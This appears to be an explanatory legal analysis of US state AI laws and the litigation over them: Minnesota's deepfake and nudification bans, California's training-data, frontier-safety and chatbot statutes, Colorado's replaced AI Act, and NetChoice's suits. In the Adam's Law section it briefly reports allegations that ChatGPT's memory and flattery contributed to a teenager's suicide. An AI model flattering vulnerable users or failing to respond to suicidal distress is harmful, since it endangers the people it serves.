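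X Corp. filed its own challenge in 2025. Provinzino denied its request for an early judgment because X had not shown that the law could harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* (2025). FindLaw reported that she dismissed X's Fourteenth Amendment claim for the same reason but let its First Amendment claim continue. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*, a page by Kohls's lawyers, says that his case is on hold for possible coordination with X's. No ruling on whether Minnesota's law violates the First Amendment had been reported by early December 2026.

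A newer Minnesota law does impose a duty on developers. Since August 1, 2026, it has banned AI "nudification" technology, which adds realistic nudity to pictures of people, with a penalty of $500,000 per violation. xAI, the developer of Grok and now part of SpaceX, sued five days before the law took effect. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal court refused an injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed. The court did not discuss whether the law restricts speech, and xAI appealed the same day. The ban remains in force for now, but xAI's delay won't help Minnesota defend the law's constitutionality.

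### What developers must disclose about training data

California's AB 2013, also from 2024, requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data they used to train any generative AI system available to Californians, including systems released as far back as 2022. The requirement took effect on January 1, 2026. The law does not restrict what anyone can say or generate. It has no exemption for small companies, but it exempts systems used solely for security, aircraft operation or national defence.

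The summary must cover 12 topics, according to the court's order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). Developers must name the sources or owners of their datasets and describe the types of data, the approximate number of data points and how the data serve the system's purpose. They must say whether they bought or licensed the data, and whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers. They must also describe any cleaning of the data, say when they collected and first used the data, and disclose whether they used synthetic (computer-generated) data.

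California's training-data law sets no penalty of its own. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that legislative staff expected the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, the same statute the nonprofits sued under to seek a freeze.

xAI sued on December 29, 2025 and posted a short disclosure the next day. California argued that the company lacked standing, meaning a real stake that entitles it to sue. But the state would not promise to accept the disclosure as sufficient, so Judge Jesus Bernal found a credible threat of enforcement. He rejected xAI's request for a preliminary injunction on March 4, 2026, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports.

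xAI called AB 2013 a "trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime", in a motion quoted by Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law*. The Constitution's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. Trade secrets can count as property, and publishing one destroys its value. Bernal accepted that a dataset might be a trade secret but found that xAI had described the industry in general and not its own data. It had not claimed to use unusual datasets or a distinctive way of cleaning them, and it had conceded that many developers' datasets overlap. xAI could have asked to give the judge such details confidentially, so the weakness was at least partly its own choice.

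xAI's vagueness claim also failed for now. The company objected that the law does not define "dataset", but Bernal pointed out that xAI used the word easily throughout its own complaint. He did not decide whether the law covers models a developer licenses from someone else, because xAI had not claimed to license any.

### Why a required fact gets a gentler test

Both AB 2839 and AB 2013 made people say things they would rather not have said. The Supreme Court's decision in Zauderer (1985) helps explain why judges treated the two laws so differently. An Ohio lawyer had placed a newspaper advertisement offering to represent women injured by a contraceptive device. The advertisement said that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that Ohio could not punish him for the advertisement's accurate legal advice or its drawing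 of the device, but could require him to mention the costs.

In Zauderer, the Court reasoned that the Constitution protects advertising mainly because it informs customers. A disclosure requirement, unlike a ban, gives customers more information, so an advertiser has only a minimal interest in withholding facts about what he sells. Under that decision, a state can require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services if the rule is reasonably related to a legitimate aim, such as preventing deception, and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome.

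This reasoning applies only to people who are selling something. A satirist forced to label a joke is making a political statement on the government's terms, so Mendez applied strict scrutiny to the label. He added that even an accurate disclosure fails if it is too burdensome. In 2019 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, had blocked a San Francisco health warning that would have covered 20% of every advertisement for sugary drinks.

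The Supreme Court limited Zauderer further in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court held that Zauderer did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. California had also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements, in as many as 13 languages, that they had no licence. The Court found this too burdensome, since even a two-word billboard would have had to include the whole notice. But it said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

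### Bernal's middle course

xAI argued that AB 2013 deserved strict scrutiny. It said that the disclosures did not propose a sale, which is the Supreme Court's usual definition of commercial speech, and that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing biased data. Bernal found no sign of that aim in the statute. The language about biased data that xAI had quoted came from a labour federation that supported the bill. He compared the disclosures to product information, because someone choosing a model might want to know, for instance, whether its developer had trained it on medical data.

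Because the disclosures were probably commercial speech, strict scrutiny did not apply. Bernal did not use Zauderer either, although he was inclined to think that the disclosures met its conditions. The Supreme Court has rarely applied Zauderer outside misleading advertising, so he chose intermediate scrutiny, which demands a closer fit between a law and its aim. (PPC Land describes Zauderer as the stricter of the two tests, but it is the more lenient.)

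The choice of standard matters because California has more to prove under intermediate scrutiny. Bernal wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But he added that evidence might later show they are of little use. He also wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, but xAI had to show that it was likely to win to get an injunction.

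The first disclosures give xAI some support for that argument. According to Popular AI, xAI and OpenAI describe their data in broad categories, such as public internet data and data from users. An illustrator could not learn from such a summary whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. If summaries this general comply with the law, they can hardly reveal trade secrets, but they also do little for consumers. Requiring more detail would make the summaries more useful but would also strengthen xAI's objections.

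The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28. Bernal has paused the case in the meantime, but the duty to disclose remains in force.

California told the appeals judges that the summaries are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit supporting the state, wants the Ninth Circuit to go further than Bernal and apply Zauderer. Its lawyers compare the summaries to ingredient labels and note that xAI compared training data to ingredients when arguing that its data were secret. In response to xAI's point that it has no economic reason to publish the summaries, they say that a tobacco company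 has no economic reason to mention cancer either, which is why governments require it to.

xAI's best precedent is a 2024 decision in which the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of AB 587, a California law on social media. That law made platforms report whether and how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges held that these reports would reveal a company's opinions on fiercely disputed subjects, so the law had to survive strict scrutiny. AB 2013 is easier to defend because the date when a company collected a dataset is not an opinion. xAI is on firmer ground with the topics that ask for purposes, such as why it cleaned its data, since a developer may have removed material that it considered hateful or politically biased.

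### Laws that require safety plans

 

Hirst and Hossain's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* describes California's Senate Bill (SB) 53, signed in September 2025, as the first American law on developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. No suit against the law had been reported by early December 2026. Some of its main duties are more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than others.

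| Duty on the largest developers | Closest comparison |
|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and follow it | Disputed: a product label or AB 587's reports |
| Publish a report with each new frontier model | Ingredient and drug labels |
| Report critical safety incidents to a state office | Price reports that drug makers file with Oregon |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Deceptive-advertising law |

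The framework is the hardest to classify. A developer must explain how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills more than 50 people, and what it does to prevent that. A challenger would argue that this requires an opinion on a disputed question, as AB 587 did. It could also cite a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision that blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the risk.

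California could answer that the glyphosate warning required sellers to repeat the state's conclusion, while SB 53 lets each developer set its own thresholds. A company that considers catastrophe far-fetched can explain why. Developers can also leave out trade secrets, which weakens any Takings Clause claim like xAI's. The burden also looks modest, since xAI published a frontier safety framework on December 30, 2025, the day after it sued over AB 2013. Complying with a law doesn't waive the right to challenge it, but it does make it harder to argue that the burden is unbearable.

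The state has a good answer to the objection about controversy, but a weaker one on whether the framework is commercial speech. Bernal relied on the buyer's need to compare products, but most of the people a catastrophe would kill are not customers. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief arguing that transparency helps people decide "as both consumers and citizens". The more a state relies on citizens' needs, the less its law resembles a product-labeling rule. California's best reply is that businesses buying a model also want to know how its developer manages serious risks.

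A ruling against such laws would also affect the deception suits against OpenAI. A company can reduce its risk of such suits by saying less about safety, but SB 53 requires it to publish a plan and penalises it for not following it.

Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear xAI's appeal could undo disclosure rules nationwide, even if xAI loses. The Ninth Circuit could rule for California simply because xAI's evidence was thin, which would settle little. If it applied the Zauderer standard, SB 53 would be fairly safe. If it held that the training-data summaries are not commercial speech, SB 53's framework would probably face strict scrutiny.

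New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties on frontier developers and is open to the same arguments. A federal challenge to it would go to the Second Circuit, which does not have to follow Ninth Circuit rulings. The Justice Department, which joined xAI's suit against Colorado's AI law in April 2026, may also challenge other state AI laws, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

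## Colorado's AI Act: a law replaced after a lawsuit and before any ruling

xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act on April 9, 2026, and five weeks later the governor signed a narrower law to replace it. No judge has ruled on any of xAI's objections, whereas judges in California ruled, at least provisionally, on the challenges to that state's deepfake and training-data laws.

The Act, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, covered AI systems that make or substantially influence important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan or a home. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) calls it the first comprehensive state AI law to impose a duty of reasonable care. The duty applied to both developers and "deployers", the businesses that use the systems, and was meant to prevent algorithmic discrimination. For example, an experimental hiring tool that Amazon later abandoned marked down résumés containing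 the word "women's" because it had learned from ten years of résumés, most of them from men.

### Two years of doubts

Governor Jared Polis signed the Act on May 17, 2024, but said he had "reservations" about it and feared a patchwork of state rules. Within a month he, Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, announced that they wanted to revise it. In May 2025 Polis and Weiser asked legislators to delay it until January 2027. Legislators didn't act until a special session that August, when they moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026, without changing the duties. Weiser, who would have to defend the law in court, had by then called it "really problematic". xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) recounts most of this history.

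In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which sets a policy of "minimally burdensome" AI regulation. Colorado's Act was the only state AI law the order named, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump objected that the Act could make AI models "produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

The order directed the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the policy. The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), the January 9 memo that created it, lists three grounds for a challenge: that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Task Force needs such grounds because a president cannot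 cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress had not passed a statute displacing state AI laws when xAI sued. The Commerce Department was supposed to publish a list of "onerous" state laws by March 11, but Jenner & Block noted in late April that it still had not.

### From complaint to pause in 18 days

xAI sued Weiser in federal court in Denver. On April 24 the Justice Department asked to join the case on xAI's side, and Weiser did not object. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico agreed the same day. He had no choice, because the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the United States join any equal-protection case that its attorney general certifies as being of general public importance.

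Also on April 24, the parties jointly asked the court to suspend enforcement. Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung granted the request on April 27 in an order that the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces. Weiser may not start an investigation or enforcement over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI hasn't requested the injunction yet and must do so within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules for applying the law. The order also covers any replacement law passed in the same legislative session.

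Chung reasoned that the pause would save money and would not harm anyone outside the case. The second point is doubtful because the Act was meant to protect job applicants and borrowers, and only Weiser could enforce it for them. Whether the pause covers a violation depends on when the violation happened, not on when Weiser acts. If an employer used a biased screening tool in August 2026, the state could not bring a case under the Act even years later, unless the court changed the order.

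Jenner & Block describe the agreement as covering enforcement against xAI, though Chung's wording contains no such limit. The difference had little practical effect that summer because, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026), Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the original law while its replacement was pending.

### What the new law dropped and kept

Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7 and the House on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The table compares the 2024 Act with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

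| Subject | 2024 Act | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Developers and deployers must take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination | No such duty |
| Assessment | Deployers must run a risk-management program and assess each system's impact | No such duty |
| Developers' disclosures | To deployers, the public and the attorney general, including risks of discrimination | To deployers: intended uses, known risks and limits, categories of training data |
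| Notice to the person affected | When a system is used in an important decision | Before the decision, with an explanation within 30 days if it goes against the person |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation | Attorney general only; until 2030, companies usually get 60 days to fix a violation first |
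| Start | June 30, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |

Suppose an employer in Denver uses software to rank applicants and rejects a woman because she scored poorly. Under the 2024 Act, the employer would have had to assess the software for bias before rejecting anyone, and the vendor would also have owed reasonable care. The new law does not require anyone to check whether the software ranks women lower than equally qualified men, but the employer must explain what role the software played, let her correct wrong information and, where commercially reasonable, give her a review by a trained person who can overrule the software.

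A rejected applicant can still sue under Colorado's ordinary discrimination laws, and legislators added a rule for dividing fault between the employer and the software vendor. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software as the vendor intended, and neither company can use a contract to shift its share of the liability to the other. That gives vendors some reason to test for bias. But one applicant can't see how the software treated everyone else, and the assessments required by the 2024 Act would have produced that kind of evidence.

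The main loss was the duty to prevent discrimination. The remaining protections are mostly a right to an explanation and a review of the decision, which may help people when the software's decision was based on a factual error. They will help less when the software is biased and the reviewer doesn't know it. Legislators don't seem to have expected much enforcement. They gave Weiser's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

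The new law may not apply to Grok, xAI's chatbot. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for important decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. xAI told the court that recruiters can use Grok to screen résumés and mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. If xAI stopped promoting such uses and banned them in its terms, it could probably avoid most of the duties.

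The new law repeals the old one only from January 1, 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 duties took effect on June 30, 2026 and last six months. The only official who could enforce them had agreed not to. In July, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) described Colorado's rules as already repealed, although a new federal proposal still singled them out.

### xAI's three objections

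Colorado has not answered xAI's claims in court, because Chung also suspended its deadline for doing so. Its likely replies follow from earlier cases.

xAI's main claim is compelled speech. It says that Colorado would have forced it to change Grok's output to match the state's views on racial justice. It relies on a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding sites for same-sex couples. The state could answer that it was regulating decisions, and that a bank that turns down a borrower isn't expressing an opinion, even if a language model wrote the assessment. In 2006 the Supreme Court observed that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring can make an employer take down a "White Applicants Only" sign without being a law about speech.

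That reply works well for hiring software but less well for the disclosures. The 2024 Act required xAI to explain publicly how it managed the risk of discrimination, and such an explanation is similar to the content-moderation reports that the Ninth Circuit let X withhold from California.

The commerce claim rests on a limit that courts have inferred from Congress's power over trade between states. A state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade far out of proportion to its law's local benefits. xAI is based in California and has no office in Colorado. The Act protected every Colorado resident, so it could have applied when a company with branches in Colorado and Texas rejected a Coloradan for a job in Texas. Colorado has the stronger precedent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly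 all the farms affected were in other states.

xAI also calls the Act too vague, because legislators did not adequately define "high-risk" systems or "historical discrimination" and left the details to Weiser. But to show that it could sue at all, xAI told the court that Grok *is* a high-risk system as the Act defines it. Its vagueness claim in California had a similar weakness. The phrase "historical discrimination" gives xAI a better argument, since reasonable people could disagree about which groups and periods it covers.

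### The equal-protection claim

xAI and the Justice Department both argue that the Act violated the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. The Department made no other claim. It said that Colorado both compelled discrimination and authorized it.

The first half of the argument concerns disparate impact, in which a practice hurts one group more than another even though nobody intended it. Suppose a lender can choose between two models that predict defaults equally well. One approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, and the other approves 58% and 50%. Under disparate-impact rules, the lender would be safer with the second model because the gap in approval rates is smaller. The Department would object that a lender who chooses a model for that reason is taking race into account. Colorado could answer that the lender uses the same model for every applicant,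 whatever their race.

Each side has some support. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black candidates had passed. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in that case that disparate-impact law would eventually conflict with equal protection. But federal employment law has included disparate-impact liability since 1971, so a ruling for the Department could endanger federal civil-rights statutes too. Colorado could also argue that the Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination added nothing to what other laws already prohibited, because it covered only *unlawful* differential treatment or impact.

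David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, objected that models should not have to "alter truthful output to comply with DEI", Axios reported. The argument has some merit when closing a gap between groups makes predictions worse. But in a case like Amazon's, the biased scores were inaccurate, and correcting them would have made the tool better at finding good engineers.

The second half concerns an exemption for diversity efforts. xAI quotes the Act as permitting discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The full provision, which Jenner & Block quote, is narrower and exempts systems used solely for "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those purposes. An employer could have used AI to advertise a job to more women, but the exemption would not clearly have let it favor women in hiring.

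### What the Task Force has done

The AI Litigation Task Force seems less likely to be behind the Justice Department's challenge to Colorado's law than the timing suggests. Jenner & Block notes that the Department's announcement did not mention the Task Force. The complaint also left out interstate commerce and preemption, the two grounds named in the January memo. The Department had earlier used the same right to join a suit against an Illinois law on the diversity of nonprofit boards, which is unrelated to AI. The Colorado case fits a campaign against diversity laws at least as well as it fits the administration's AI policy.

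Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes the intervention as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the executive order. As of early December, there were no reports of a second attempt. The Justice Department set up another AI task force in November, but Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026) says it will coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI. The threat of lawsuits had not stopped other states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly doing so.

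### What is left for the court

Weiser published draft rules for the new law on August 11. Byte Back reports that they extend the duties to "midstream" developers, which stand between a system's original maker and the business that uses it, and set out when software "materially influences" a decision. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page, a public hearing was scheduled for October 26 and final rules are required before January 1. By early December, there were no reports that Weiser had adopted them.

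The lawsuit is still open, but by mid-November the only new activity since April concerned a lawyer's withdrawal, and xAI had neither amended its complaint nor asked for an injunction. If Weiser adopts the rules in late December, xAI will have until late January to file. The new law would then take effect while Chung's order still blocked enforcement, and violations in its first weeks or months would go unpunished. Weiser's second and last term ends in January, so his successor will probably have to decide how hard to defend the law.

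EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) suggests that the new law may make some or all of the claims moot, leaving the court nothing to decide on them. That seems most likely for equal protection, because legislators removed both the duty and the exemption that the Department attacked. The Department might then have to leave the case, since it joined under a right limited to equal-protection claims. The commerce claim is largely unaffected, because the new law still protects Colorado residents from decisions made elsewhere. The speech claim is weaker than before, because developers now have to describe their systems' known risks only to business customers, much as a manufacturer supplies a manual.

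### How much the lawsuit caused

After failing to revise the Act for two years, the legislature did so within five weeks of xAI's lawsuit. A working group had already drafted a replacement before the suit, so the suit may not explain the change by itself. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group's *Concerning the Use of Automated Decision Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) is dated March and has nearly the same title as the final law. Like that law, it would repeal the 2024 Act and replace it with rules on automated decisions.

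The dispute over who should be liable for discrimination was also nearly resolved by then. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that language Polis released in March made developers liable when a customer used their software as designed. Legislators put much the same rule into the final law. They also had a deadline unrelated to xAI's lawsuit, since their session ended in mid-May and the Act would take effect in June.

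The suit could still have mattered by changing what would happen if the talks failed. Before April, consumer groups that disliked the compromise could block it, and the full 2024 Act would take effect on June 30. After Chung's order, blocking it would have left them with a law that nobody would enforce and that a judge might later strike down. The order also gave businesses less reason to compromise, because they no longer faced enforcement in the summer and could have waited for a better offer in 2027.

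The bill still passed both chambers in nine days, with what CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026) calls broad bipartisan support. Legislators rarely move that fast on a bill they are still negotiating, so the suit probably made an existing deal more certain to pass and had little influence on its terms. The suit's clearest effect was the pause, which began before the bill existed and also covers the new law.

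### Changing a duty without a ruling

xAI obtained that pause with a 75-page complaint and a joint motion. It didn't have to show that it was likely to win, as it did in California, because Weiser agreed to stop enforcement. An attorney general may do this for good reasons, such as saving money on a law the legislature is about to replace. But a statute passed by elected legislators was suspended by agreement between its opponents and an official who disliked it, and nobody in the case represented the people it protected.

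The effect of this kind of pressure depends on how much a state wants to keep its law. xAI used a similar free-speech argument against Minnesota's "nudification" ban, but the state opposed its request for an injunction. The court refused the request, partly because xAI had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch.

Because no court ruled on the 2024 Act, companies and legislators elsewhere know no more about whether its duty of reasonable care is constitutional than Polis did when he signed the Act. They do know that a state that copies the duty is likely to face a lawsuit, possibly with the federal government on the other side, and some legislatures may decide not to try for that reason alone.

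## Chatbot safety statutes and the trade-association suits against child-protection laws

Colorado's legislators dropped their duty of care five weeks after xAI sued. California's legislators, by contrast, passed a chatbot safety statute in 2025 and a much stricter one in 2026. Both statutes let injured people sue, so judges will have to apply them and may also have to decide whether they are constitutional. The best guide to their constitutionality is a series of suits against laws protecting children online. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, filed most of these suits.

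### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) in October of that year, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which are AI systems that respond in a human-like way and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over many conversations. It exempts bots used only for customer service or productivity, bots in video games that can discuss only the game, and simple voice assistants. ChatGPT probably counts as a companion chatbot even though many people use it for work, because the productivity exemption covers only bots with no other use.

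A company that offers such a chatbot to Californians must tell users it is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. The chatbot may not talk to anyone unless the company maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. The protocol must include referrals to a crisis service for users who express suicidal thoughts, and the company must publish details of it. The company must also disclose that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

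When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell them they are talking to AI, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from producing sexual images or urging them to have sex. These duties depend on actual knowledge, so a company that never asks users' ages has fewer of them.

From July 2027, companies must report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals they made. That number will be hard to interpret because a high count could mean that a chatbot detects distress well or that many of its users are distressed, and the law doesn't require companies to estimate how many cases they missed.

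Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

### Adam's Law and New York's statute

On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed SB 1119, named "Adam's Law" after Adam Raine. The state Senate had passed it 39 to 0 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119*, 2026). OpenAI, which Raine's parents are suing, supported the bill (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill because he feared it could amount to a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

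The table compares both California laws with New York's, which took effect in November 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes the New York law and SB 243 as among the first of their kind. The Adam's Law column follows the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

| Subject | New York (2025) | SB 243 (2025) | Adam's Law (2026), for users under 18 |
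|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every three hours | If users would be misled; every three hours for known minors | Repeated during long conversations |
| Suicide | Detection and crisis referral | Protocol with crisis referral | Protocol with crisis referral, plus further steps if a threat is imminent |
| Default limits | None | None | One hour per session, two hours per day, no memory of past chats, no push notifications |
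| Outside checks | None | Annual report to the state | Independent audits, the first due by 2029 for existing chatbots |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Anyone injured | Public prosecutors and harmed children |

The states agree on crisis referrals and on telling users that they are talking to a machine. There is more dispute over who should be able to sue. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to how a proposed extension of SB 243 would interact with the right to sue, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

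Much of Adam's Law reads like a response to the Raines' complaint, in which they blame ChatGPT's memory, its flattery and OpenAI's rushed testing. The law turns memory off by default, requires reasonable measures against "excessive praise or flattery", and makes companies assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot. The Raines also want chatbots to have to end conversations about suicide, but the law does not require this.

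Under the text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or connect the child directly to a crisis line. Lecher reports a stricter rule, that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects such a threat. A company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

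Adam's Law also makes it harder for children to recover money. If a company leaves out ten required break reminders, and a girl who would have stopped spends $300 on extras in the app, she could claim $10,000 under SB 243. Adam's Law replaces SB 243's duties to known minors with its own. It allows suits over the new duties only for actual harm, and financial harm must exceed $1,000, so she would get nothing. Public prosecutors could still seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation, or up to $15,000 if the violation was intentional.

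The dates also seem to leave a gap. California statutes normally take effect on January 1, so the old duties to minors would end then, but most of the new ones start on July 1, 2027. Read literally, neither law would require break reminders for children during those six months. The suicide protocol in SB 243 would remain in force throughout.

### How breaking a statute becomes negligence

A safety statute can also matter in an ordinary negligence suit. Under negligence per se, the doctrine Megan Garcia invoked against Character Technologies, jurors may not have to work out what a reasonable company would have done if the defendant broke the statute. In a 1920 New York case, a man driving his buggy at night without the lights the law required died in a collision with a car. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that leaving off the lights without an excuse was negligence in itself.

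In some states, violating a statute establishes breach in a negligence suit, while in others it is only evidence of breach. California presumes negligence if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the injury was of the kind the statute was meant to prevent, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a careful person trying to obey the law would have done.

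Suppose a California company's software checks typed messages for suicidal thoughts, but its engineers never connected it to voice chat. In March 2026 a 16-year-old says aloud twelve times that she wants to die, and the chatbot never mentions a crisis line. She overdoses and survives, with losses of $400,000.

Her lawyers can point to the statute's duty to refer users who express suicidal thoughts, which has no exception for speech, instead of having to produce evidence that reasonable companies screen voice chats. A judge would easily find that the legislature meant to prevent harms like an overdose and to protect people like her. Jurors would still have to decide whether a referral would have prevented the overdose, which is the hardest question in the ChatGPT cases too. If they decided it would have, they would presume the company negligent. The company could rebut that presumption if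 the screening had failed during a brief outage that its engineers were already fixing, but not if nobody had ever connected the screening to voice chats.

To base a claim on a statutory breach, a plaintiff must have suffered the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner had ignored a rule requiring pens for animals on deck, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the plaintiff lost because the rule was meant to stop the spread of disease. Similarly, a chatbot user who had an allergic reaction after bad medical advice could not base a claim on the company's lack of a suicide protocol.

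The girl could recover her $400,000 under SB 243 itself, so the doctrine would add little except a chance at punitive damages if the company had acted with malice. The doctrine would matter more in New York, where only the attorney general can enforce the chatbot law, though a judge might take that limit as a sign that legislators did not want private suits.

Negligence per se works best when a safeguard is missing. SB 243 requires a company to maintain a protocol but does not clearly require the protocol to succeed every time. OpenAI says ChatGPT told Adam Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and a company with a record like that could argue that it had complied. Jurors would then again have to decide whether the protocol was good enough. Compliance wouldn't end the case, because both California laws leave a company's other legal duties in place.

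The Raines cannot use SB 243 this way because Adam died before it became law. The seven plaintiffs who sued in November 2025 cannot use it this way either. The Raines instead invoke older statutes through California's Unfair Competition Law, including the criminal ban on aiding or encouraging suicide and the licensing rules for psychologists. The criminal statute requires deliberate conduct, so OpenAI can argue that nobody at the company meant to encourage suicide.

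SB 243 will be more useful to people harmed since January 2026, if they were in California and the harm was suicide or self-harm. The Tumbler Ridge families meet neither condition.

### NetChoice and the Design Code

California's legislature unanimously passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act in 2022. The act covers online businesses that children are likely to use, including businesses that publish nothing. It would have required them to write reports on the risks to children, estimate users' ages, limit their use of children's data, and avoid "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate people's choices). NetChoice sued before the law took effect, and two courts have each ruled on it twice, according to the Ninth Circuit's *Netchoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2026).

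In 2023 Judge Beth Labson Freeman blocked the whole California law. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit agreed with her only about the risk reports and the provisions tied to them. Businesses would have had to assess whether their services exposed children to harmful material and then reduce that risk, so the state was in effect making them judge speech on its behalf.

The court sent the rest back because NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law in all its uses. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in Moody v. NetChoice, a judge must work out everything the law applies to, then decide whether its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh the legitimate ones, but NetChoice had talked mainly about social media.

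Freeman blocked the whole law again in March 2025, this time because she thought nobody could tell whether children were likely to use a service without examining its content. The Ninth Circuit disagreed on March 12, 2026. It reasoned that a business could be covered on the basis of its own user data alone if the data showed many young users, which could be true of a ride-hailing app or a ticket seller. NetChoice had offered no evidence about such businesses.

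The judges also lifted the block on the age-estimation requirement. They pointed out that a business could avoid estimating ages by giving everyone the privacy protections meant for children, and that California had evidence of estimation methods that required no extra data.

The judges left both the data limits and the ban on dark patterns blocked because they found them too vague. One rule barred using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being. That clearly covered helping an abuser find a child, but the judges could not tell whether it also covered lost sleep or hurt feelings. California had borrowed another standard, the "best interests" of children, from custody cases. A family judge applies it to one child after hearing evidence, while a website would have to apply it to millions of children in advance.

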